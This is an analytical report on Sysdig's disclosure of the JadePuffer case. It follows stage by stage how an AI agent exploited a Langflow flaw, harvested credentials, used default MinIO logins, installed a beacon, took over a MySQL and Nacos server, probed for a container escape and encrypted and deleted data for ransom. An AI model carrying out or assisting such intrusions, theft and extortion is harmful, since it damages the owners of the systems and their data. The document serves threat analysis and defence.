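# The JadePuffer ransomware attack, stage by stage, as disclosed by Sysdig

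## What Sysdig published and what its evidence was

JadePuffer is Sysdig's name for the operator of an extortion attack that an AI agent carried out in late June 2026. The agent broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and access keys. From that server, it logged in to a separate production database server and gave itself an administrator account. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted entire databases. A ransom note in a new database table gave a Bitcoin address for payment and a contact email address.

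Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, made the case public on 1 July 2026. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, assessed it as "the first documented case of agentic ransomware", an extortion operation that a large language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells runtime threat detection, software that watches running cloud systems for signs of a break-in. Clark's report advises readers to use this kind of software, and Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a March report on other break-ins at Langflow servers, matches the stages of those attacks to detection rules in the company's product. This interest does not make Sysdig's findings wrong, but it is a reason to separate what the company recorded from what it concluded.

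Clark classes JadePuffer as an "agentic threat actor", Sysdig's term for an attacker whose capability comes from an AI agent instead of a toolkit that a person runs. The operator is the person or group that set up and directed the agent. Many news reports, and at times Clark, use the name JadePuffer more loosely for the agent or the malicious code. In August, Clark said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *JADEPUFFER* (2026) that Sysdig was tracking more than 100 agentic threat actors and that JadePuffer had done a good deal more than most of them.

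### Ransomware, agents and payloads

Ransomware is an attack that makes data unusable and demands payment for its return. Usually the attacker encrypts the data, scrambling it with a secret key, and then offers to sell the key. Many criminal groups also copy the data out of the victim's systems first (exfiltration) and threaten to publish it. In Clark's account, every earlier ransomware attack had a person at the keyboard, or at least a person who wrote its script. The claim that this attack was a first is about who did that work, and Clark says none of the individual techniques was new.

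An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools. The model only produces text, but some of that text can be program code, which the software around the model can run. The software can then return the output to the model as more text, and the model uses it to write its next piece of code. In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Crystal Morin (2026), a cybersecurity strategist at Sysdig, similarly describes the attackers' agents that Sysdig has watched as reading the output, working out the next step and carrying it out, with no person deciding each move.

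*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) analyses an earlier example of this loop, an intrusion on 10 May 2026, the first by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured. The agent asked a cloud service for a list of stored secrets and, twenty seconds later, requested one of them by a name from that list. On another machine, it read a database password from a file and used it in its next query. Clark concedes that an ordinary script could do the same if its author had written enough code to interpret every reply. But a script that meets an unforeseen problem, such as a missing file or an unfamiliar database, stops or falls back on whatever its author prepared, whereas an agent can write something new for the situation.

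The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow that allows remote code execution, which means running one's own code on another party's machine over a network. Langflow has a function that checks Python code for its users, and in unpatched versions anyone can use this function to run any Python program on the server without logging in. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-3248 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to Clark, the agent used it to deliver every payload in the attack, including the ones that did their damage elsewhere. A payload is a piece of code that an attacker sends to a compromised machine to run there.

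### The two machines

Langflow lets people build AI applications by dragging blocks around a screen and connecting them. The finished applications need access to paid language models, databases and cloud accounts, so a Langflow server tends to accumulate keys and passwords for them. Clark notes that teams often set up such servers quickly and without network controls, which adds to their appeal to attackers. The Langflow server in this attack also gave access to MinIO, file storage that works like Amazon's S3 but runs on an organisation's own machines. Organisations use it to keep backups, application data and AI models. The agent got into MinIO with the software's default login and took a file of credentials.

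The production database server was a different machine, and Clark identifies it as the real target. It ran MySQL, a database program, and Nacos, software from the Chinese company Alibaba. Large applications often consist of many small services that run separately. Nacos stores the settings of those services and helps them find one another on the network. On this server, Nacos kept the settings and its own list of users in MySQL, so anyone with full control of MySQL could rewrite or destroy them without logging in to Nacos.

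Both servers were open to the internet. The agent sent the Langflow server a payload that ran there and connected to the database server, and the output came back along the same path. The agent logged in to MySQL as root, the account with unrestricted rights. Sysdig did not see the agent find the root password on the Langflow server or anywhere else, and Clark says the password's origin is unknown.

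The term "lateral movement", for an attacker going from one compromised machine to others, usually suggests machines on one organisation's network. The July report is ambiguous about whether the two servers had the same owner, which affects who the victim was. In the August podcast, however, Clark said that the attacker used the Langflow server to attack "a third-party server", which suggests two different owners. If so, the Langflow server was a launching point, and the only known connection between the machines is that the agent used one to reach the other.

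### What Sysdig recorded

Sysdig's evidence is a collection of captured payloads and output that they produced. There are more than 600 payloads by the July report's count, and the report includes excerpts from about ten. On the podcast, Clark recalled the number less precisely as "6 to 800".

Sysdig's record of the Langflow server is close to complete. Sysdig could see which commands ran, what they returned, which files the agent saved and deleted, and the scheduled task it installed to keep the server contacting the attacker's infrastructure. Sysdig saw the production database server only through the code aimed at it and the replies that came back to the Langflow server. Clark respects this limit in the passages on the database server, which repeatedly say that captured payloads "show" the agent doing something.

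Indirect evidence of this sort can still be strong. If a payload tries a login and the reply contains a valid session, the login worked. If a payload tries to delete a database and the next one changes a setting that had blocked the deletion, the earlier reply must have revealed a problem. Comments in the code are much weaker evidence. One payload includes a comment that the data had already been backed up to another server, which Clark treats as the agent's own claim, with no sign of an actual copy. The captured code may also be an incomplete record, because the database server was reachable from the internet. The operator could have connected to it by another route, before or after, without leaving a trace in the capture on the Langflow server.

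Sysdig withheld the victim's name and blacked out database names that might have identified it. The July report gives timings to the second for one exchange that lasted less than a minute, but no calendar date. The late-June date comes from CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a news article based on an interview with Clark. The report also doesn't give the operation's total length. Clark writes that the payloads ran in "a compressed window", and elsewhere mentions sessions weeks apart, so the late-June date may apply only to the part that ended in extortion. Morin said on the podcast that this part, the attack on the production database up to its destruction, took about 30 minutes.

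Nobody outside the operation knows which language model the agent used. Clark states that Sysdig could not see the agent's configuration or its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work. CyberScoop reports that the researchers found evidence of more than one model, but it doesn't name the models or describe the evidence. The article's next sentence lists OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini as services whose access keys the agent collected, not as the models behind the attack. The missing system prompt matters more than the model's identity, because without it researchers cannot determine how much of the plan came from the operator and how much came from the model.

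### Whether the Langflow server was a decoy

The Langflow server was probably a honeypot, a vulnerable machine that security researchers put on the internet on purpose to record what attackers do with it. This is an inference, since neither the July report nor the August podcast uses the word or says who owned the server.

The plainest hint that this was not an ordinary server is a slip in Clark's wording. Clark writes that when the agent saved the stolen MinIO credentials to disk, the file landed "inside the jail" and entered the log as "a captured artifact". A jail is an isolated part of a computer from which a program cannot reach the rest. Many ordinary servers have jails, but they do not log an intruder's files as captures.

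Part of Sysdig's case that the attacker was an AI agent rests on how it reacted to hidden text planted for it to find. Clark said on the podcast that "we were able to seed that system" with this text. Seeding a system requires control over what it shows visitors. Sysdig had done this before. *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 29 May in which an agent obeyed a marker planted in a server's error message.

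Sysdig has also said that it runs decoys of this type. According to its March report, the company set up honeypots running vulnerable copies of Langflow, across several cloud providers and regions, within hours of the announcement of a new Langflow flaw. JadePuffer used a different flaw, so the report shows that Sysdig runs such decoys but not that the attacked server was one. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned in July to the same Langflow server, where the original flaw was still unpatched. A business that had suffered a break-in and then a public report about it would normally have patched the server or taken it offline.

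A decoy would explain the jail, the planted text and the unrepaired flaw all at once, while the theory that the machine was a Sysdig customer's real server needs a separate explanation for each. Still, a customer might have let Sysdig watch a real server and hide text on it. The machine was also a launching point for the destruction of somebody else's data, which people who run decoys usually try to prevent by restricting outgoing connections.

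If the inference is right and the Langflow server was a decoy, the keys and passwords on it were probably bait, and their theft harmed nobody. The break-in would then be weak evidence of how the agent would fare against a machine whose owner was trying to keep it out. The recording would be more trustworthy, because a decoy has little legitimate activity that could be confused with the attacker's. These points don't apply to the database server, which Clark describes as the victim's production machine. Clark also removed names that referred to the victim's customer data from the published code.

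### One source, many retellings

Dozens of articles can make a case look well attested even when they all rely on one document. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Clark's opening paragraphs at length. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* credits Sysdig's report for its account. Muncaster (2026) is slightly more cautious, using the verb "claim" in the headline *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*. CyberScoop and the Microsoft podcast added facts, but those came from Clark and Morin, and the podcast's host presented no data from Microsoft.

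The security industry's write-ups also rely on Sysdig. *JadePuffer* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, cites Sysdig's analysis as the basis of its account. The security vendor WatchGuard's *Ransomware Tracker (Entry #356)* acknowledges that most of what is known comes from Sysdig's research. A blog post by the security company Brandefense warns that a single vendor's team reported the incident and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it.

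Some retellings also include claims that are not in their source. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that the attacker pivoted "through weakly protected object storage" on the way to the database, which implies that the files in MinIO helped the attacker reach it. Clark reports no such link and says the origin of the database password is unknown. WatchGuard writes of ransomware "across the network", but Clark describes encryption inside one database on one server.

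Outsiders can check parts of the story. In May 2025, well before JadePuffer, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added the Langflow flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Any competent programmer can read the printed excerpts and judge whether such code would do what Clark says it did. Confirming whether it ran against a real company's server, and with what result, would require Sysdig's unpublished logs or word from the victim, which has not been publicly named.

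## The break-in at the Langflow server and the search for secrets

### A code checker that ran the code

Langflow users can edit the Python code behind the blocks they connect, so Langflow has a function that checks this code. In versions before 1.3.0, the function required no login and ran part of the code it was checking. Together, these two faults make up CVE-2025-3248.

Researchers at Horizon3.ai, a company that sells automated security testing, found the flaw in early 2025 while reading Langflow's source code. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, describes spotting the suspicious function within a few minutes but needing longer to see how an attacker could use it. The function picked out only the statements that load other code or define new functions, and it checked each definition by having Python execute it.

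When Python executes a function definition, it doesn't run the code in the function's body until something calls the function. But it immediately evaluates certain other expressions in the definition, such as a default value for one of the function's inputs. Hostile code in one of those expressions therefore runs during the check, even though nothing calls the function.

Sunkavally also showed that the hostile code can return its output to the sender by deliberately raising an error and putting the output in the error message, which Langflow sends back. An AI agent needs some way to receive output. Clark does not explain in the first report how the output was returned in June, but in the July follow-up describes code that used Langflow's error messages in this way.

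Version 1.3.0 made the code-checking function require a valid login before doing anything else, which alone would have kept JadePuffer's agent out. Logged-in users could still run code on the server, which Langflow allows by design and without a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can touch). The function also still executed the code it was meant to check. According to the security company Resecurity, this behaviour later received its own identifier, CVE-2026-0770, and affected versions up to 1.7.3. The developers removed it in the 1.10.1 branch, where the function compiles the code without running it.

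### From the fix to the attack

Horizon3.ai reported the flaw to Langflow's maintainers on 22 February 2025. They merged a fix on 5 March and released it on 31 March. The flaw's catalogue entry appeared on 7 April, and two days later an outsider published working attack code. According to Sunkavally, Censys, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed more than 500 Langflow servers open to the internet at that time. Most or all versions before 1.3.0 seemed vulnerable.

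GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, rates this flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. CISA added it to its vulnerability list on 5 May 2025 and set 26 May as the deadline for fixing it. By then, attackers were already using the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners and open remote command lines, according to a researcher at the security company Qualys in SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*.

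The best-documented earlier campaign spread Flodrix, malware that adds a machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Its controllers use the botnet to knock websites and other services offline by flooding them with traffic. Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet* reports that the attackers first collected the addresses of exposed Langflow servers and obtained published attack code. On each server they ran short commands to learn which account they controlled, what settings and keys the Langflow process held, what an administrator had recently typed and how the network was laid out. Then they installed Flodrix. A government alert, CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow*, also links the flaw to Flodrix.

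JadePuffer's agent began in much the same way, so its first steps are weak evidence that AI was involved. Attackers had also searched Langflow servers for keys before. Plushcap's *NATS-as-C2*, a summary of another Sysdig post, describes an operation called KeyHunter that broke in through a Langflow flaw in May 2026 and collected cloud credentials and AI keys.

The fix was almost fifteen months old when JadePuffer struck in late June 2026. Attackers were still trying the flaw on 22 July 2026, when the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs decoy servers, counted 32 such connections, according to data on the GCVE page. The page also contains two copies of CISA's entry. One, last updated in February 2026, lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown", and the other, which is undated, lists it as "known". CISA apparently changed the entry, but the page does not show when, or whether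 JadePuffer was the reason.

### The survey and the search for keys

Once the agent could run code, it collected the name of the account it was running under, the operating system, the machine's name, its network connections and the running programs. An attacker uses this information to judge what the account is allowed to do and what else the machine can reach. The payloads were Python programs encoded in Base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This encoding keeps a program's quotation marks and line breaks intact in a web request and hides recognisable words from simple filters.

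The search for secrets came straight after the survey. On a server like this, many secrets are stored in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers often put keys there to keep them out of the program's code, but any code running inside the program can read them all at once. Trend Micro saw the Flodrix attackers request the list of these variables and notes that it can expose AI keys, cloud credentials and database logins. In Sunkavally's demonstration, the list included the username and password of Langflow's chief administrator.

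Langflow servers tend to accumulate such credentials, so Horizon3.ai's advisory, *H3 2025 0025*, warns that an attacker who takes over the server can reach any data source connected to it.

Clark lists four groups of secrets that the agent searched for in parallel:

- **Keys for AI providers**, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. A thief can use such a key to run language models at the owner's expense, a practice known as LLMjacking. Clark points out that an attacker whose agent runs on stolen keys pays almost nothing for it, although the keys this agent looked for do not reveal which model was driving it.
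- **Cloud credentials**, which can give control over rented servers and storage. The search named Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei explicitly, and it also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
- **Cryptocurrency wallets and seed phrases.** A seed phrase is a list of words that can restore a wallet on any device, so whoever has the words can spend the money.
- **Database passwords and configuration files**, which can open a way to other machines.

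The Chinese providers are the most distinctive entries on this list, but they are only weak evidence of what the operator was after and don't indicate the operator's nationality. They fit the later target, since Nacos is common in systems built on Alibaba's technology, and an operator who expected such systems would want the matching keys. However, the search also covered the three big American providers, so it may just have been thorough, and the model could have written the list without any instruction from the operator.

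Clark lists the secrets the agent searched for but does not say which ones it found. Some retellings miss this distinction. For example, SC Media's *1st ‘agentic ransomware’ JADEPUFFER invades database at machine speed* says that JadePuffer harvested AI keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. A Langflow server would rarely hold a cryptocurrency wallet. Searching for wallets took the agent a few extra lines of code, so their presence on the list does not imply that there were any.

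### Langflow's own database

Langflow keeps its working records in a database, which on this server ran on Postgres. According to Clark, the agent copied stored credentials, API keys (the passwords that programs use with online services) and user records from the database. It wrote the data to files on the Langflow server, reviewed them and then deleted them.

The agent probably saved the data to a file first so that it could read it in portions. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a whole database may not fit. The payload that later fetched a credentials file from MinIO also limited its output, printing only the first 3,000 characters.

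*JADEPUFFER* (Kumar, 2026), an analysis of Sysdig's report by the security vendor Securonix, classes the deletion as removal of traces, a standard category of attacker behaviour. The deletion may equally have been routine tidying, because code from language models often cleans up its temporary files. It hid nothing from Sysdig, which was recording as the files were created and deleted. On a server that nobody was recording, the owner would have lost the easiest way of finding out what the intruder had copied.

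Clark does not print the code for this step or say how many records the database held. The July follow-up confirms that the agent took credentials from the database before it turned to other systems, but does not say what the agent used them for.

### Probing the internal network

Many organisations protect services by giving them addresses that work only inside their own network. That protection fails when an attacker controls a machine on the inside, because that machine's requests look like ordinary internal traffic. The agent used the Langflow server this way, scanning the range of internal addresses and trying services by name.

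It looked for databases, file storage, secret stores (programs that hold passwords and keys for other programs) and service-discovery systems such as Nacos. When it found one, it tried default credentials, the usernames and passwords that software is installed with. These work only if nobody has changed them, but they are in the public documentation and very likely in language models' training data.

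MinIO is the only internal service that Clark describes the agent getting into. Clark does not say whether the others rejected the default logins or did not exist. Clark also does not say that this scan found the production database server, or explain how the agent got that server's address.

### The MinIO episode

The agent tried MinIO at two addresses, a conventional internal name for the service and the address any machine uses for itself. Both are standard where MinIO runs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Clark says that organisations use MinIO widely but that it rarely features in attacks.

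The agent moved from harmless requests to sensitive ones, starting with a health check, which needs no login and only confirms that the service is running. It then asked for administrative information. Next it sent MinIO's factory-default username and password and requested a list of buckets, the top-level storage areas in S3-style systems. The request succeeded, even though real S3-style services normally expect a cryptographic signature on each request and the code Clark published sends the username and password directly. This is another small sign that the store and its keys were bait.

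At one point the agent requested a reply in JSON format, but the server answered in XML. The agent then switched to code that could read XML in the layout S3 uses and sent the request again. Clark treats this as one of several cases in which the agent diagnosed a failure and corrected it.

The switch to parsing XML is weak evidence of an AI at work. S3's use of XML is public knowledge, and a programmer who knew the service well would have written for XML from the start. A script could also have contained both parsers. The order of events supports Clark's case more strongly, since the XML code appeared only after the XML reply. Clark prints the corrected code but not the failed attempt, and gives no times for either, so readers cannot judge how quickly the change came.

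The list showed buckets for application data, backups, machine-learning files and Terraform state. Terraform is a program that creates cloud servers, databases and network rules from an engineer's written description. It records what it created in a state file, so that it can compare the real system with the description the next time somebody makes a change.

A Terraform state file can give an attacker a nearly complete plan of the target, including which machines exist, their addresses and how they connect. Collecting this information would otherwise take a lot of noisy scanning. State files also often contain passwords and keys in readable form, because Terraform stores the settings of everything it builds, and a database's settings can include its administrator password.

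The agent listed the files in every bucket and prioritized the Terraform bucket and another that held internal configuration. It fetched two files by name from the configuration bucket. One was a .env file, a text file of settings that a program loads as environment variables. The other was credentials.json, which the agent copied to the Langflow server. This file contained a service's configuration, including an access key and its matching secret, which together work like a username and password for a program. Clark writes that both appeared in full in the attacker's terminal.

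Clark doesn't mention the agent downloading a Terraform state file, which is surprising because the agent had prioritized that bucket. The bucket may have been empty, the file names may have looked unpromising, or Clark may have left the step out. Clark also doesn't report the contents of the .env file. In the conclusion, Clark writes that the agent "harvested and reused credentials", but the account of the attack doesn't identify any payload that used the key pair from MinIO.

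### The half-hourly beacon

The agent also added an entry to the server's crontab, the list of jobs a Linux machine runs on a schedule. Every 30 minutes, the new job sent a web request, known as a beacon, to a server the attacker controlled. Clark lists the same network address for the source of the break-in and the destination of the beacon, so the operator apparently used one machine for both.

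Clark and Kumar both classify the scheduled job as persistence, a way to keep access to a machine after the first break-in. The printed version is a weak example. It opened a connection, waited up to five seconds for a reply and ignored any that came. It could not fetch new instructions, and it sent no stolen files. It only showed the operator, 48 times a day, that the Langflow server was still running and that nobody had removed the job.

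Updating Langflow would have fixed the original flaw but left this job in place, because the operating system runs the schedule. The beacon would have kept reporting from a server the attacker could no longer enter. The attacker didn't need another way in, though, because the flaw was still unpatched in July.

### What left the server

In the July follow-up, Clark writes that there was no evidence of data exfiltration in the first campaign. The statement comes in a passage about double extortion, in which attackers encrypt data and also threaten to publish stolen copies. In that sense it is consistent with the rest of the account, because Sysdig reports no bulk transfer of files from the Langflow server, though it seems to conflict with the fact that the attacker saw an access key.

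Credentials are different because they are short enough for a payload to print in its ordinary output. An access key and its secret come to a few dozen characters. The agent sent its payloads from outside the server, so anything they printed had to cross the network to reach the agent. The MinIO key pair therefore did leave the server, which is the clearest loss in Clark's account of the first machine.

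The same reasoning applies to Langflow's database, though the amount is less certain. Clark says the agent reviewed the copied records. If the language model did the reviewing, the records it looked at went out as output, but it may have looked at all of them or only a few. Clark reports that the agent fetched the .env file, but he does not report that its contents appeared on the attacker's side. There is no public evidence that the agent found any AI keys, cloud credentials or wallets in its wider search.

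The owner of a real server could not rely on these distinctions. An intruder who could read a key may have copied it, and could then keep using it until someone cancels it. Kumar advises organisations to replace every exposed secret and limit what the new ones permit.

### Safeguards at each step

Nearly all of these steps have known countermeasures. The table lists those recommended by Clark, Kumar and Sunkavally, along with others that follow from how each step works.

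| Step | Safeguard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry through the code checker | Update Langflow, or keep it off the public internet | The agent cannot run code on the server |
| Survey of the machine | Run Langflow under a restricted account, with an alarm for unexpected programs | The survey reveals less, and defenders get an early warning |
| Search for keys | Keep keys in a separate secret manager, out of reach of programs that face the web | The search finds little of value |
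| Copying of Langflow's database | Store few credentials in it and give each one narrow rights | The copying still works, but the copy is worth less |
| Probing of internal services | Let the Langflow server connect only to the services it needs | Most of the probes get no answer |
| MinIO login and file retrieval | Replace the factory-default login, and store Terraform state elsewhere | The agent cannot list or fetch the files |
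| Half-hourly beacon | Block outbound connections to unapproved addresses, and watch for new scheduled jobs | The signal never arrives, and the new job gives the intruder away |

Updating Langflow matters most, because every later step depended on that first entry. The attacker got in through a missing login check in Langflow's own code, so strong passwords would have made no difference. Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, which sells password management tools, told SC Media that every entry point JadePuffer exploited came from a failure to manage credentials. That describes MinIO well, but not Langflow.

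Langflow's database is the hardest thing to protect once an attacker is inside. Langflow has to read its own records to work, so code running as part of Langflow can usually read them too. A secret manager has a similar weakness if Langflow can request any key from it at any time. Clark therefore advises keeping secrets away from processes that outsiders can reach over the web, as well as moving them into a manager.

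Limiting outbound connections from the Langflow server would have stopped the beacon, but probably not the theft of the MinIO key pair. A payload's output can return in the reply to the attacker's own request, and a firewall that blocks new outbound connections normally lets replies through. The limits would have had their greatest effect on the next stage, when the agent connected from the Langflow server to the production database server. The operator would then have had to attack the database from another machine, which was possible because the database server was also open to the internet.

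## The takeover of the production database server

### The unexplained root password

The attack on the production database server began with a successful login as MySQL's root user. The agent had just spent the first stage collecting credentials, but Sysdig never saw it find the root password, and Clark calls the password's origin unknown.

CyberScoop, which interviewed Clark, says that a person must have obtained the password in an earlier compromise. It does not quote Clark on this point, so the explanation could be Clark's or the reporter's inference from the interview. ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* reports that Clark clarified that a person found the initial credentials for the break-in. This only makes sense for the database server, since the break-in at the Langflow server needed no credentials. Sysdig did not revise its account after these interviews,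 and the version of Clark's report that links to the July follow-up still calls the password's origin unknown.

An earlier compromise is plausible, but the attacker could have got the root password in other ways. Attackers run programs that try common passwords on any MySQL server they can reach, and criminals sell each other working logins. Clark's published code replaces the password with a placeholder, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was easy to guess. The password could also have come from Nacos. Clark advises never letting Nacos connect to its database as root. If it did so on this server, its settings file contained the root password, and anyone who had broken into Nacos before could have read it.

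The operator probably gave the agent the password and the server's address. Clark told CyberScoop that a human chose the victim, and Sysdig's nearly complete record of the Langflow server doesn't show the agent finding the login. If the Langflow server was a decoy, this is even more likely, because its owner would have had no reason to store the root password of someone else's production database on it.

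Some accounts explain the gap by pointing to the credentials from the first stage. Expert Insights' *Sysdig Uncovers First Known Agentic AI Run Ransomware Campaign* says the attackers used harvested credentials to pivot to Nacos. No payload that Clark describes does this, but the mistake is easy to make because Clark's conclusion refers loosely to reused credentials.

### Whether this was lateral movement

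Summaries of this step usually say that the agent went further into a network it had already entered. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) correctly says that the source of the root password is unknown, but also that the agent "moved deeper into the network". SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) uses almost the same phrase. Both suggest that the database was on an internal network behind the Langflow server, where outsiders could not reach it.

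There is little evidence for this. In August, Clark described the machine as a third party's server, which suggests otherwise. So does Clark's advice in the July report to limit outbound connections so that a compromised machine cannot reach "external databases". The July follow-up calls the database server "downstream", which could mean that it was connected to Langflow in normal use, or only that it came later in the attack.

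The takeover counts as "lateral movement" if the term covers any use of one compromised machine to attack another, but not if it means spreading through one organisation's internal network. Anyone with the root password could apparently have logged in without going through the Langflow server, though MySQL would then have recorded a different source address.

Dividing an internal network into separate zones would not have protected a database that accepted root logins from outside. Clark recommends strong, unique passwords and a list of approved source addresses for management ports. A stronger password would have helped only if the attacker had guessed the old one. An address restriction would have worked even if the attacker had stolen the password, unless the Langflow server was on the approved list.

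### Three routes into Nacos

Root access to MySQL already gave the agent control of the data that Nacos stored there, but the agent also attacked Nacos itself. It used three routes, which Clark says it tried at the same time.

Clark does not explain what the agent stood to gain, but an administrator account in Nacos offers some things that access to the database alone does not. The administrator can see which services are running and where, and can change their settings through Nacos, which passes the changes on to the services. The account would also keep working if the victim changed the MySQL password.

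Older versions of Nacos had a login bypass, CVE-2021-29441. Nacos often runs on several servers that send requests to one another, and these versions skipped the login check for any request labeled as coming from another Nacos server. Outsiders could add that label to their own requests and read settings or create accounts without a password. Clark says that the agent exploited this family of flaws but does not say what it gained. Expert Insights writes that the bypass used the Langflow vulnerability, which is a separate flaw in different software.

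**The forged login token.** When a user logs in, Nacos issues a token called a JWT, a short piece of text that identifies the user and carries a signature computed with a secret key. When the user sends the token back with a later request, Nacos uses the key to check the signature. Anyone who has the key can therefore write a token in an administrator's name, and Nacos will accept it without asking for a password. Nacos used to come with a default key, which according to Clark has been public since 2020 and remains unchanged in many installations.

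Clark's report contradicts itself about whether the forgery worked. It says the agent forged "a valid JWT" with the default key, and its closing list of lessons includes an unchanged default key among the weaknesses the attack relied on. In between, however, Clark writes that the forgery got the response "custom secret in use" and that the agent abandoned this route.

The passage about the failure is more likely to be right, because it gives a specific result and explains what the agent did next. "Valid" may only mean that the token had the correct format, but that reading does not explain the remark about an unchanged key. The Next Web repeats the remark, saying no one had ever changed the key. If the server had a custom key, somebody had changed it, and that change kept the forged token out.

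The response is oddly worded, because servers normally reject a bad token without describing their own key. The agent's code may have printed the phrase itself after a plain refusal. If so, the custom key is still the obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is less direct.

A database name in Clark's published code also suggests that the first two routes had little chance of working. One of the databases that the agent later marked for deletion was named after Nacos version 2.3.2. By that version, the developers had fixed the 2021 bypass and stopped supplying a default key. The name does not prove which version the server was running in June 2026, but the agent was logged in as root and could have seen the name before trying either route. On the podcast, Clark said that language models have no problem trying every way they can and "going down wrong paths", and that this makes them noisy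 attackers.

In the third route, the agent added an administrator account directly to the MySQL database where Nacos kept its list of users. This took two new entries, one for the username and password and one giving that user the administrator role, and did not depend on any flaw in Nacos. Of the three routes, this is the only one Clark clearly reports as successful, and it worked on the second attempt.

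### The failed login and the correction

Like most software, Nacos stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a string of characters that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to turn back into it. When someone logs in, Nacos checks the password they typed against the stored hash. To add a user directly to the database, the agent therefore had to compute a hash with bcrypt, the method Nacos uses.

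Clark gives the times of five events, all in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

| Time | What happened | Seconds from the failed login |
|---|---|---|
| 19:34:24 | The agent created the administrator account | 12 before |
| 19:34:36 | It tried to log in to Nacos with the account and received no token | 0 |
| 19:34:48 | It tried Nacos's default login and generated a hash for a simpler password | 12 after |
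| 19:35:07 | It deleted the account and created it again with a hash made in a different way | 31 after |
| 19:35:18 | It logged in successfully | 42 after |

The likely fault was an empty password hash. The first payload started a second Python process to compute the hash and stored whatever that process printed. If the second process could not load the bcrypt library, it would have printed nothing where the payload looked for the hash. The payload did not check for this, so it would have created an account with a blank hash, and no password would have worked.

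Clark attributes the fault to the second process's PATH, the list of folders in which a computer looks for programs. The computer must have found some version of Python, because otherwise the payload would have stopped with an error before creating the account. It probably found a different installation from the one running Langflow, and that installation lacked bcrypt. This would explain why the final payload could load the library without installing anything.

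At 19:34:48 the agent tested two possible explanations. It tried Nacos's default username and password, which would have shown whether logins were working at all and, if nobody had changed them, given it an administrator account. It also tried a simpler password, in case the symbols in the original had been garbled when one program passed them to another. But the agent again generated the new hash through a second Python process, so this attempt probably had the same fault as the first.

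Clark does not publish that payload or its output. The next payload suggests that the agent had learned from the output that the hash was the problem. It loaded bcrypt directly, printed the library's version to confirm it was available, and only then replaced the account. The replacement had a new password and a hash made in a new way, so the successful login does not show which change mattered. But the version check makes sense only if the agent suspected the library.

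The agent sent the corrective payload 31 seconds after the failed login. It logged in successfully 11 seconds later, 42 seconds after the failure and 54 seconds after it first created the account. The Decoder correctly describes the 31 seconds as the time until the agent sent a corrected command. Clark's introduction says less precisely that the agent went from a failed login to "a working fix" in that time. The fix worked, but the agent had not yet logged in successfully.

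Of the 31 seconds, the agent took 12 to send its tests and another 19 to send the correction, which Clark describes as 15 lines of coordinated code. Clark told CyberScoop that the agent "read the error", but the published timeline includes no error message about bcrypt. The login returned no token, and the first payload never displayed any error from the second Python process. Unless the unpublished test produced such a message, the agent tried things and inferred the fault from the results. Clark argues that a person would have needed much longer, and counts the speed as evidence that an AI was in control.

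The episode is the most widely quoted part of the attack, but it may have contributed nothing to the damage. Clark reports no use of the new account after the successful login. The payload that encrypted the Nacos settings connected directly to MySQL as root, which the agent could do before it created the account.

### The search for a way out of the database

Being root in MySQL is different from being root on the machine that runs it, because the operating system limits what MySQL can do with the machine's other files and programs. The agent tried several rounds of payloads over about eight minutes to find a way past this limit. Success could have given it access to everything else on the machine, including any backups stored there.

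MySQL can save the result of a query to a file and can read a file into a query result. The agent first tested both functions by writing a short file and reading it back. It then tried to read three items that belong to the operating system or to Docker, which is software for running programs in containers. One was a system file that can reveal whether a program is running inside a container, and another held the machine's name.

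The third was the Docker socket, through which Docker receives commands. Docker can start containers with access to the whole machine, so a program that can send commands through the socket can usually take over the machine. Clark calls the attempts to read the socket and the container file a textbook check before an escape. The report does not say whether MySQL was running in a container.

Two further payloads checked which disks and folders were attached to the system, which paths MySQL had permission to use, and whether the agent could exploit user-defined functions. These functions extend MySQL with compiled code that runs as part of the database program, so a malicious one can run operating system commands. An attacker usually has to place the code in the folder from which MySQL loads such extensions, which a well-configured server does not allow.

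Clark reports no successful escape and does not publish the replies to these probes. The agent probably had little chance of escaping. Many standard MySQL installations restrict file reads and writes to a single folder, the one where the agent put its test file. If that restriction was in place, the attempts to read files elsewhere would have returned nothing. MySQL's file functions also cannot send instructions through a Docker socket, so even if the agent had found a socket, it would have needed another tool to use it. The only container escape that Sysdig attributes to this operator came in the second attack, in July.

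To end the check, the agent issued a command to delete a test table, if one existed, and then wrote a small file to record that the clean-up was complete. Nothing in the published code removes the earlier test file, and MySQL's file functions cannot delete files, so the clean-up seems to have left two files on the server. Both had names containing hacker slang for taking over a machine, which would have made them easy for an investigator to recognise.

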